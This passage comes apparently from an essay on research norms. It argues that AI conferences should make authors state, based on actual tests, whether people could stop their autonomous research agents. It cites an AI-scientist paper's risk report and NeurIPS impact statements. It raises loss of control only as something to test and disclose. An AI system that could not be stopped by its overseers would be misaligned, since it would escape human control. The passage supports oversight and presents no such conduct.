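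Some authors already do part of this voluntarily. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) presents a system that carries out research starting from an existing paper. Its impact statement advises against using the system to prepare real conference submissions and argues that researchers in this area have a responsibility to report risks, including concrete failures. Its main concern is bad papers rather than loss of control, but treating disclosure as a responsibility is an early stage of a professional norm.

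There is little evidence that justification alone has changed what researchers do. Most NeurIPS authors stopped discussing harms once they no longer had to. Researchers in computer security and medicine did become more careful, but the rules there were enforced through rejections, laws or funders.

Requiring a justification might work better here because the question is partly factual. An author can copy a sentence about "potential societal consequences" from last year's paper, but someone has to run a test before claiming that a person could stop the agents. If the conference published the answers, other researchers could repeat the test and embarrass a lab whose claim was false. A lab that answered "nobody could stop it" would give its critics something specific to condemn, and one that refused to answer would have to explain why to the people it wants to hire.
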